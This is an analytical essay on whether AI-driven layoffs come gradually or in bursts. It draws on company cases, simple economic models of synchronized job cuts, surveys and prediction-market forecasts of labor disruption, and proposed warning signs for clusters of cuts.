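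Another possibility is that Amazon needed the money. It expected its capital spending, much of it on data centers for AI, to rise by 60% in 2026 to more than $200 billion. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts the job cuts, thinks many technology companies are cutting jobs to help pay for AI. Whether or not the jobs are being replaced by AI, he said, "the money for those roles is" (CBS News, 2026).

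Amazon's job cuts could not have paid for its data centers. If each of the 30,000 jobs cost $200,000 a year, removing them would save $6 billion a year, about 8% of the $75 billion increase in capital spending. The cuts may have reassured investors that Amazon was watching its costs.

Ordinary companies need even less money from layoffs to pay for AI. The US firms that spend most heavily on AI planned to spend at least $2,800 per employee in 2026, according to the executive survey by Barrero and colleagues. If each job costs $100,000 a year, a firm spending $2,800 per employee could cover its whole AI budget by cutting fewer than 3% of its jobs. Paying for AI at that level would not by itself explain a 17% cut like Intuit's.

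Meta also said it was shifting investment toward AI. Andrew Tran, a product designer who lost his job there in May, told CBS News that he didn't think AI had directly replaced his role. One employee's view is weak evidence of why Meta cut 8,000 jobs, though it fits the idea that a company can cut staff because of AI before AI can do their work.

A company that cuts staff to pay for AI can do so as soon as it sets a new budget, even if it has no surplus posts. It may have to hire again if the investment disappoints. Ken Matos, an organizational psychologist quoted by CBS News, expects companies to put some of the money back into hiring once they have set up the technology. Posts cut because they were surplus would be less likely to return.

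### Reversed cuts

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia eliminated 45 customer service posts after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank then received more calls instead of fewer, and it had to ask staff to work overtime and managers to answer calls. It later reversed the cut. The bank admitted that its assessment had overlooked relevant factors and that the posts had not been redundant, according to Abdel-Fattah.

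The cut was tiny for a large bank, but the case is unusually informative because the bank said what went wrong. The discrete claim rests on the assumption that companies keep surplus posts for too long and then remove them together, whereas this bank removed posts that were never surplus. Several more cases like this would make AI layoffs look sudden for a different reason, which is that managers act on a forecast before testing it.

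Ford had a similar problem with quality control. It rehired 350 experienced engineers after its automated systems failed to prevent a costly fall in vehicle quality. According to Abdel-Fattah, Ford has acknowledged that many of its most experienced engineers left before it could record what they knew. Losing such knowledge makes large job cuts expensive, and Ford recognized the cost only when warranty claims rose.

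IBM is a less convincing example of a reversal. It automated about 94% of routine requests to its human resources department and later announced plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. But those plans covered jobs across the company, so they don't show that human resources staff got their old jobs back.

Reversals attract attention, and Abdel-Fattah accepts that the best-known cases may not be typical. She found no documented reversal at Amazon, Salesforce or Shopify by mid-2026, and suggests that problems may take longer to appear there or that more of the work at digital companies may suit AI. A simpler possibility is that reversals have gone unnoticed, because a company that quietly hires back a few hundred people over a year has no reason to announce it.

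### Do companies blame AI for other cuts?

The research firm Forrester calls it "AI-washing" when companies use AI to justify layoffs they are making for other reasons, or lay people off too early in the hope of savings from AI. In the second case, AI is still the reason for the job cuts, even if the company overestimated what it could do.

There is good reason to suspect the first practice. Many companies hired too many people during the pandemic. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025), Andy Challenger said some industries were correcting after that hiring boom even as they adopted AI. Chris Martin, a researcher at the jobs site Glassdoor, attributed layoffs at healthy companies partly to years of intense competition for workers.

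Layoffs at a growing company do not by themselves show that AI has taken over the work. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, announced 1,700 job cuts without blaming AI, after its sales rose 16% and its gross profit 19% in 2025. Its finance chief said the cuts would remove unnecessary layers so that engineers could concentrate on engineering. Amazon gave much the same reason for its own cuts.

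Investors give companies another reason to attribute layoffs to AI-driven efficiency rather than weak sales. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told CBS News that investors usually dislike layoffs but react better when a company presents them as part of an AI strategy.

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data company Lightcast, said the data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) quotes her to support the view that employers' explanations go beyond the evidence. She is right about mass replacement, but national figures can't test those explanations, because AI could have caused all 142,393 announced cuts and still made little difference to the figures.

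Companies also have reasons to hide the role of AI. In an August 2026 poll by CBS News and YouGov, 61% of US adults said AI would ultimately mean fewer economic opportunities for most people. Blaming AI for layoffs can frighten the remaining staff and put off applicants. At Montefiore, the union's contract would require the hospital to meet union leaders if it was replacing workers with AI, so how the hospital described the changes had practical consequences.

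Axios reported that executives had become more careful by August. Etsy's chief executive said AI had not driven the online marketplace's 220 job cuts but was changing the skills the company needed. Microsoft's head of personnel said AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles the company eliminated in July but was changing how people worked. Patreon, a platform for paying artists and writers, cut 20% of its staff and gave a similar explanation.

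These statements don't rule out AI as a contributing cause. AI contributes to a cut if it changes how people work and the company then needs fewer of them, even if no software does any one person's job. Earlier in the year, some of these companies might have called the same decision an AI layoff.

The monthly figures suggest that wording did matter, since technology companies kept cutting jobs while mentioning AI much less. From March to July, technology companies announced 115,693 cuts for all reasons, and employers in all industries attributed 100,409 cuts to AI. From August to October, technology companies announced another 22,478 cuts, but employers in all industries attributed only 8,688 cuts to AI.

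The later cuts may have had different reasons, and they did not all come from the same companies. In the July report, Andy Challenger said companies had moved from hedging to citing AI aggressively, though he expected new regulations to make them more careful. The months up to July fit his description, and the more cautious statements that followed fit his expectation. A change in wording probably explains at least part of the fall in the AI count, so the October low is weak evidence that automation had slowed.

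For the same reason, the November jump is weak evidence that automation had sped up. P&G and Allstate are large, established companies outside the technology sector, and Andy Challenger noted that such companies were tying AI to long-term plans for how they work. AI-attributed cuts had been rare outside technology, so this would be an important change if it continued, but one month with one very large plan is not enough to establish a trend.

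### Did a change of phase cause any of these cuts?

A company's history can show that a shift from experimentation to cost optimization caused job cuts only if the company first used AI with little change in staffing, then decided to save money, and then cut jobs whose work AI could already do. There must also be evidence of the decision from before the cuts, because inferring the decision from the cuts would make the argument circular.

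The timing of Amazon's layoffs is consistent with AI as the cause. Jassy predicted a smaller corporate workforce in June 2025, and the first round of cuts followed four months later. But he later gave another reason for that round, and Amazon has not said how many jobs AI had made unnecessary by then. Years of rapid hiring could also explain the cuts, as they did at ASML.

Salesforce is a more relevant case for the question of surplus posts, because staff numbers fell in the support department, where AI was doing the work. Benioff attributes the fall to AI, but he does not describe an earlier period in which the company kept support staff it no longer needed. The department could have shrunk steadily as the software improved.

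Block made the kind of cut the discrete claim predicts. But the size of the cut doesn't show what the employees were doing beforehand, and a company that overhired can cut just as deeply. Block would be the strongest case for the claim if there were evidence that AI had taken over much of their work while staffing stayed level.

Klarna fits the cost-optimization phase best, since its chief executive admitted that the company had focused on cutting costs. Yet it shrank its workforce by 38% without a large round of layoffs, mainly by not replacing people who left. Its example suggests that staff turnover and a company's willingness to wait can matter as much as its phase.

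None of these histories shows that a change of phase caused a cut. P&G may provide a better test because it has already published its target for 2030. If its product-supply workforce shrinks by a similar amount each year until then, the plan will count as gradual despite the November headlines. If staffing hardly changes until 2029 and then falls by a quarter, researchers will need to check whether P&G's AI improved that year or its budget changed.

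## From company decisions to forecasts of labor disruption

Most forecasts of AI job losses are about whole countries, but individual firms make the cuts. Whether national losses come steadily or in a burst depends on how many firms cut jobs at the same time.

### One thousand firms

One thousand firms identical to the one in the fixed-cost model would each cut 45 posts every 2.2 years. AI makes 20 posts a year surplus at each firm, so together they would cut 20,000 a year. If they restructure at unrelated times, about 37 of them would do so in any month, removing about 1,670 posts, and this total would barely change from month to month.

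At any moment, these firms are spread evenly between 0 and 45 surplus posts. If the cost of restructuring halved at every firm on the same day, the threshold for making cuts would fall from 45 surplus posts to about 32. About 29% of the firms would already be above the new threshold and would cut immediately. These firms have an average of 38 surplus posts each, so together they would cut about 11,200 posts in one month, nearly seven times the usual number.

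Job cuts then slow while the firms that have just restructured build up a new surplus. About 37 other firms still reach the threshold each month, but each now removes 32 posts instead of 45. The total drops to about 1,180 posts a month, 29% below the old rate, and stays there for 19 months. Someone checking the figures a year after the burst might conclude that AI was eliminating fewer jobs than before, although it was making posts surplus as fast as before the burst.

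The firms cut about 33,500 posts over the burst and the quiet spell, compared with the 31,600 they would have cut in the same time without the trigger. The trigger therefore added only 6% to the losses but put a third of them into a single month. At the end of the quiet spell, the firms that had cut posts together reached the new threshold together and cut another 9,300. Real firms build up surplus posts at different rates, so this second burst would be much more spread out.

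How suddenly the trigger comes matters as much as its size. If the cost of restructuring halved steadily over a year instead of overnight, the firms would cut about 2,350 posts a month during that year, 41% more than usual.

Even after a sudden trigger, firms would probably cut jobs more slowly than this, since Elsby and colleagues found that real workplaces respond sluggishly to shocks. After a change in output per worker, movements between size classes were only about a tenth as large as in the models. The 11,200 posts are best read as an upper limit for this example, and a real group of firms might cut them over several quarters.

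### Very large employers

The 1,000 firms are all the same size, which makes their total smoother than it would be in a real economy. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) shows that if a country has N equal firms whose ups and downs are unrelated, the swings in its total output are 1/√N times as large as those of one firm. With a million firms that each vary by 12% a year, total output would vary by only 0.012%, while actual output varies by around 1%.

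The second-largest firm in a country is roughly half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third of the size, and so on. With firms this unequal, swings in the total shrink in proportion to 1/ln N instead of 1/√N, where N is the number of firms. For a million firms, √N is 1,000 but ln N is only about 14, so individual firms' ups and downs no longer cancel out. Using the actual sales of US firms in 2008, Gabaix calculates that unrelated shocks to firms would make national productivity vary by 0.63% a year. Shocks specific to the 100 largest firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in US output growth.

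Suppose the 1,000 firms had sizes like these but still produced 20,000 surplus posts a year in total and each restructured every 2.2 years. The largest firm would account for 13% of those posts. Each time it restructured, it would remove about 6,000 posts, more than three times what all 1,000 firms remove in an average month. So the national figure would jump even if nothing prompted firms to restructure at the same time.

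Layoffs at large firms make total job losses uneven only if those firms make proportionately large cuts. If restructuring cost the largest firm the same $5 million as every other firm, its best policy would be to cut about 520 jobs every ten weeks, and total losses would be fairly smooth. Gabaix similarly assumes that the percentage swings in a firm's output do not shrink as the firm grows. For example, Walmart's new supermarkets are subject to the same head-office decisions as its old ones. Amazon's two rounds of layoffs suggest that the same is true of job cuts at some large employers. However, Gabaix measured firms by their sales, and a company can have enormous sales and few employees.

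### What could make firms cut together

A recession would affect the most firms. It would weaken demand, make job cuts easier for managers to justify, and lead fewer people to quit. According to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), a panel of macroeconomists considered a recession unlikely in the near future. Their most common answer for when the next one would start was 2029 or later, and they thought the most likely cause was a collapse in AI spending.

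AI job cuts would be hard to predict in a recession that followed an AI bust. Firms whose AI already works would still have surplus posts and would be under more pressure to save money. But AI suppliers short of cash might raise prices or improve their models more slowly, and managers might trust the technology less after the bust.

Investors can also press firms to cut jobs. In the fixed-cost model, this pressure leads managers to assign a higher cost to each surplus post. Doubling that cost has the same effect on the threshold as halving the cost of restructuring, so 29% of the firms would again cut at once. A recession caused by an AI bust would probably bring such pressure. According to Econbrowser, technology companies make up between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500, so a collapse in AI spending would be hard to separate from a stock market crash.

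Executives may also encourage one another to cut jobs. When Block made its large cuts in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. By October, official figures still showed very few layoffs, so his example had not led to widespread cuts.

A jump in AI's abilities works differently because it adds surplus posts. Suppose a new model makes ten more posts surplus at each of the 1,000 firms in one day, as many as normal progress adds in half a year. The 22% of firms that already had at least 35 surplus posts would reach the threshold and cut about 11,100 posts between them. This burst is almost as large as the one caused by cheaper restructuring, but no quiet spell follows immediately. The other firms keep cutting at the old rate of 1,670 posts a month for 21 months because their threshold has not moved. Researchers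 could use this difference to judge whether a real burst came from better AI or a change in budgets.

Firms would take different amounts of time to adopt a more capable AI model, so their job cuts would be spread out. A jump in AI ability is therefore a less plausible trigger for simultaneous cuts than a recession, unless the new model fits into systems that firms have already built.

The last possible trigger is cuts by rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, start from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all of the saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm that sells to workers. In their model, N identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate:

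- acting separately, each firm automates (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks
- to make their combined profit as large as possible, each would automate (s − ℓ)/k

Here s is the saving per automated task, ℓ is the spending that all the firms together lose per automated task, and k is how quickly automation gets harder as a firm does more of it.

Suppose a person costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.3, so s is 0.7. Suppose also that displaced workers replace 30% of their lost income and that workers spend half of their income on these firms' products, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If k is 1, five competing firms each automate 63% of their tasks, although they would all earn more profit at 35%. A monopoly would stop at 35%, because it would bear the whole loss of spending.

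The model explains why firms might automate too much, but not why they would do it at the same time. It has all firms choose once, together, and each firm's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, so one firm's cuts don't prompt another's. Outside the model, they could do so in two ways. Lost spending weakens demand, which in Koenders and Rogerson's model makes it cheaper to reorganize, and a rival with lower costs can take customers by cutting prices. A forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* makes the point about rivals, suggesting that heavy users of AI may force everyone else to adjust faster.

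The size of the trap also depends on how much workers spend on their own industry's products. Calder's clerks buy almost no wholesale medical supplies. If the share spent on their industry's products were 1% instead of half, the five firms would automate just under 70% of their tasks, and the joint optimum would be just over 69%. The argument therefore matters mainly for consumer spending as a whole, which governments and central banks can partly support. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that such support doesn't change each firm's incentive to automate, which only a tax on automation would correct.

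### Why speed matters when the total is fixed

A burst of job cuts can do more harm than a slow decline, even if the same number of jobs disappear. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) isolates the effect of speed by modeling two cases in which AI eventually takes over 35% of all work and has already taken over a tenth of that. In both cases, adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, but going from 10% to 90% of its final extent takes 14.6 years in one and 4.4 years in the other.

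Displaced workers have to retrain or find another route to a new job, and the system that helps them has limited capacity. Without a queue, this would take the average person about nine and a half months. At its peak, the slow transition displaces 2.6% of the workforce a year, and Levy Yeyati's main case sets the system's capacity at that same rate. The fast transition displaces almost 9% a year at its peak, so the queue gets much longer. More of the retrained workers also enter their new occupations at around the same time, which temporarily lowers pay there. More people decide that waiting isn't worth it and leave the labor force, for example by retiring or claiming disability benefits.

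In the slow transition, 8% of displaced workers leave the workforce for good, compared with 26% in the fast one. Both transitions displace 31.5% of the workforce in the model, so the permanent loss rises from about 2.5% of all workers to about 8%.

A faster transition also brings the benefits of AI sooner. To offset the extra harm, AI would have to raise labor productivity by 7.2% by the time adoption is complete, or by 12% if the free time of people who leave work is given no value. Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with gains of 4.1% to 9.4%, based on OECD estimates. Only the higher figure would justify the faster transition, and only if free time is valued.

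Individual firms have little reason to consider how the timing of their layoffs affects other people in the queue, because firms don't pay for the earnings those people lose. In the slow transition, one extra layoff at the peak makes everyone else in the queue wait longer, which costs them a total of 1.29 years of average earnings. The same layoff five years later costs them 0.46 years.

The 8% comes from a survey of displaced US workers, but nobody knows the system's true capacity. If that capacity were half as large, the shares leaving for good would be 24% and 45%. Levy Yeyati also assumes that every job AI takes over puts someone out of work. A firm that shrinks through attrition adds nobody to the queue, although people looking for their first job find fewer openings. The figures therefore best fit a transition through layoffs.

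Adoption is smooth in this model, so it leaves out the extra harm from synchronized cuts. To illustrate with the 1,000 firms, suppose every cut is a layoff and other employers can hire 2,000 people a month. The usual 1,670 layoffs a month then cause no queue for jobs. After a burst of 11,200, the queue takes about 14 months to clear, even though new layoffs have dropped to 1,180 a month.

### What current forecasts predict

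Someone planning for job losses needs to know how many there will be, when they will come, and what could change either estimate. Most forecasts cover only some of this.

The best-known warning comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). US unemployment was 4.6% in late 2025. It could reach 10% in 2030 by rising a little over one percentage point a year, or by staying level until 2029 and then jumping. Both paths would fit the forecast but call for very different preparations.

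In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, they expected labor force participation, the share of adults who have or want a job, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of that decline, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

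The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, adds a figure of 59.1% for 2030. Participation would therefore fall by 0.7 points a year until 2030 and by 0.2 points a year after that. The survey gives no more detail than this about the timing of losses. The economists were also very unsure. Their range for 2030 in this scenario runs from 54.7% to 62.3%, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, so it includes both a steep fall and almost no change.

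They also expected unemployment of 6% in both 2030 and 2050, up from 4% in 2025, as Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports. Unemployment could stay at 6% between those two years, but it could also spike, for example to 12% in 2035, and then fall back. The unemployment rate also excludes people who have given up looking for work, as many do in Levy Yeyati's model, so it can understate the disruption.

The survey included no question about what would happen in a recession, and its scenarios differ only in how capable AI becomes. Yet Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

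Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, comes closer to showing how employment might change over time. Its median forecast has US employment up 1% in 2027, down 0.5% in 2030 and down 4% in 2035. But a median or average forecast can look smooth even if every forecaster expects a sudden drop. Suppose ten forecasters all expect employment to fall by 4% in a single year between 2026 and 2035, and each picks a different year. Their average forecast falls by 0.4% every year, although none of them expects a gradual decline.

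Individual Metaculus forecasters differ widely. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* quotes one, Ľuboš Saloky, who expects employment to be about 11% lower by 2035 once people who have stopped looking for work are included. Another, Patrick Molgaard, expects slower losses and points out that employment of photographic process workers took five years to halve after 2010, although digital cameras had already made their work obsolete. Even that decline averages 13% a year, which an employer losing 10% of its staff annually could not have matched through attrition alone.

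Some people in Silicon Valley see AI as a "normal technology" that will transform the economy as gradually as earlier ones did. SIEPR considers history the strongest argument for this view, since earlier technologies also created new jobs and total employment grew. Firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but clear economic gains did not appear until the late 1990s. This history is a good argument against a sudden transformation by 2027, but a weaker argument that job losses will be steady, because routine jobs disappeared mainly around recessions and computers took over much of that work.

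| Forecast | What it predicts | Path or endpoint | Depends on a recession? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Unemployment of 10–20% within five years | Endpoint | No |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, if AI progress is rapid | Participation of 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050 | Two dates | No, only on AI progress |
| Metaculus forecasters | Employment up 1% in 2027, down 0.5% in 2030, down 4% in 2035 | Rough path | No |
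| "Normal technology" view | Gradual change, with new jobs replacing old ones | Shape of a path, without numbers | No |
| Levanon, Gopinath and Tasci | Heavier losses in or after the next recession | Timing, without a total | Yes |

The forecasts that depend on a recession don't include an estimate of how many jobs would be lost in one. The numerical forecasts don't depend on a recession, so combining the two kinds would require a separate estimate of those losses.

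### How good have AI forecasts been?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared AI forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September.

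Forecasters did better in 2025, at least on some tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%. Of the test forecasts it discusses, only the one for a cybersecurity test was far off, with AI scoring 20 percentage points higher than expected.

Forecasters' record on jobs looks much better. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a research center, found no clear link between AI use and employment.

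AI has improved faster than forecasters expected, while employment has changed roughly as they expected. However, a forecast of no change in employment is right every year until the change begins, so its accuracy is little evidence of when that will be. Two explanations fit the record so far. Better AI may not easily let firms reduce staff, in which case the forecasters understood firms better than they understood the technology. Or firms may now have more posts they no longer need than anyone planned for.

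### A forecast that allows for a recession

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if something else happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander lists conditional ones among the remaining challenges.

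Here is a simple one for job losses over the next two years. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a recession. If one comes, AI eliminates 5% of jobs, in addition to those that the recession would have cost anyway. If none comes, AI eliminates 1%. The average is

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%

Neither case produces the average loss of 1.8%. In a region with a million jobs, a government that prepared for the average would expect 18,000 people to need help, but the actual number would be either 10,000 or 50,000. Publishing both numbers, with the chance of each, would be much more useful than publishing the average.

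The numbers here are invented to illustrate where the gradual and discrete claims differ. Suppose a recession raises job losses from AI only slightly, to 1.5%, if firms shrink steadily.

| | Chance | Loss if firms save up their cuts | Loss if firms shrink steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recession | 80% | 1% | 1% |
| Recession | 20% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Average | | 1.8% | 1.1% |

The two forecasts are identical as long as the economy grows, so two good years would not show which is right about recessions. The low job losses of 2026 are therefore weak evidence about the bottom half of the table.

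A full forecast would need more conditions than this. If a collapse in AI spending is the most likely cause of a recession, the chance of a recession also depends on AI. And 5% is too high if the recession starts while most firms are still running pilots.

### Warning signs of a cluster of cuts

The number of jobs that firms cut each month gives no warning in the 1,000-firm example. It stays at about 1,670 right up to the day of the trigger. Useful warning signs would show that surplus posts are building up, that firms are becoming readier to remove them or that many firms have begun to do so:

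- Large firms put AI agents to work across whole departments, but neither their staffing nor their output changes. SIEPR calls the pace of adoption one of the most important indicators of the timing of AI's effects. It is less worrying when sales are growing.
- Fewer people quit, which leaves firms less room to shrink without layoffs.
- More finance chiefs set targets for staff savings from AI. Executives have tended to expect more cuts than they made, so a sudden change in their answers would mean more than a high level.
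- Credit becomes harder to get for companies building data centers. Econbrowser reports that the largest cloud companies plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026, and asks whether financial conditions will sustain it.
- New competitors built around AI start to undercut established firms on price, as Pell does to Calder.
- The number of firms announcing cuts rises, along with the number of industries they come from. In the 1,000-firm example, 37 firms restructure in a normal month and about 300 restructure in the month of the trigger. A single giant can eliminate as many posts as a cluster of smaller firms, so a count of posts can't distinguish the two, but a count of firms can.
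- More workplaces lose at least a tenth of their staff in one quarter. This would confirm that a cluster had begun, but too late to prepare for it.

None of these signs has a record of predicting labor disruption from AI, and several could appear for other reasons. For example, people quit less in any weak job market. A rise in the first three together among firms with flat sales would be more worrying than a rise in any one of them.

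Early warning is valuable mainly because retraining programs take time to expand. About 72% of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed supported more retraining for workers whose jobs AI threatens, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that economists saw only a 10% chance that the policy would be adopted. In July, hundreds of economists called for immediate action on AI's economic effects, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).
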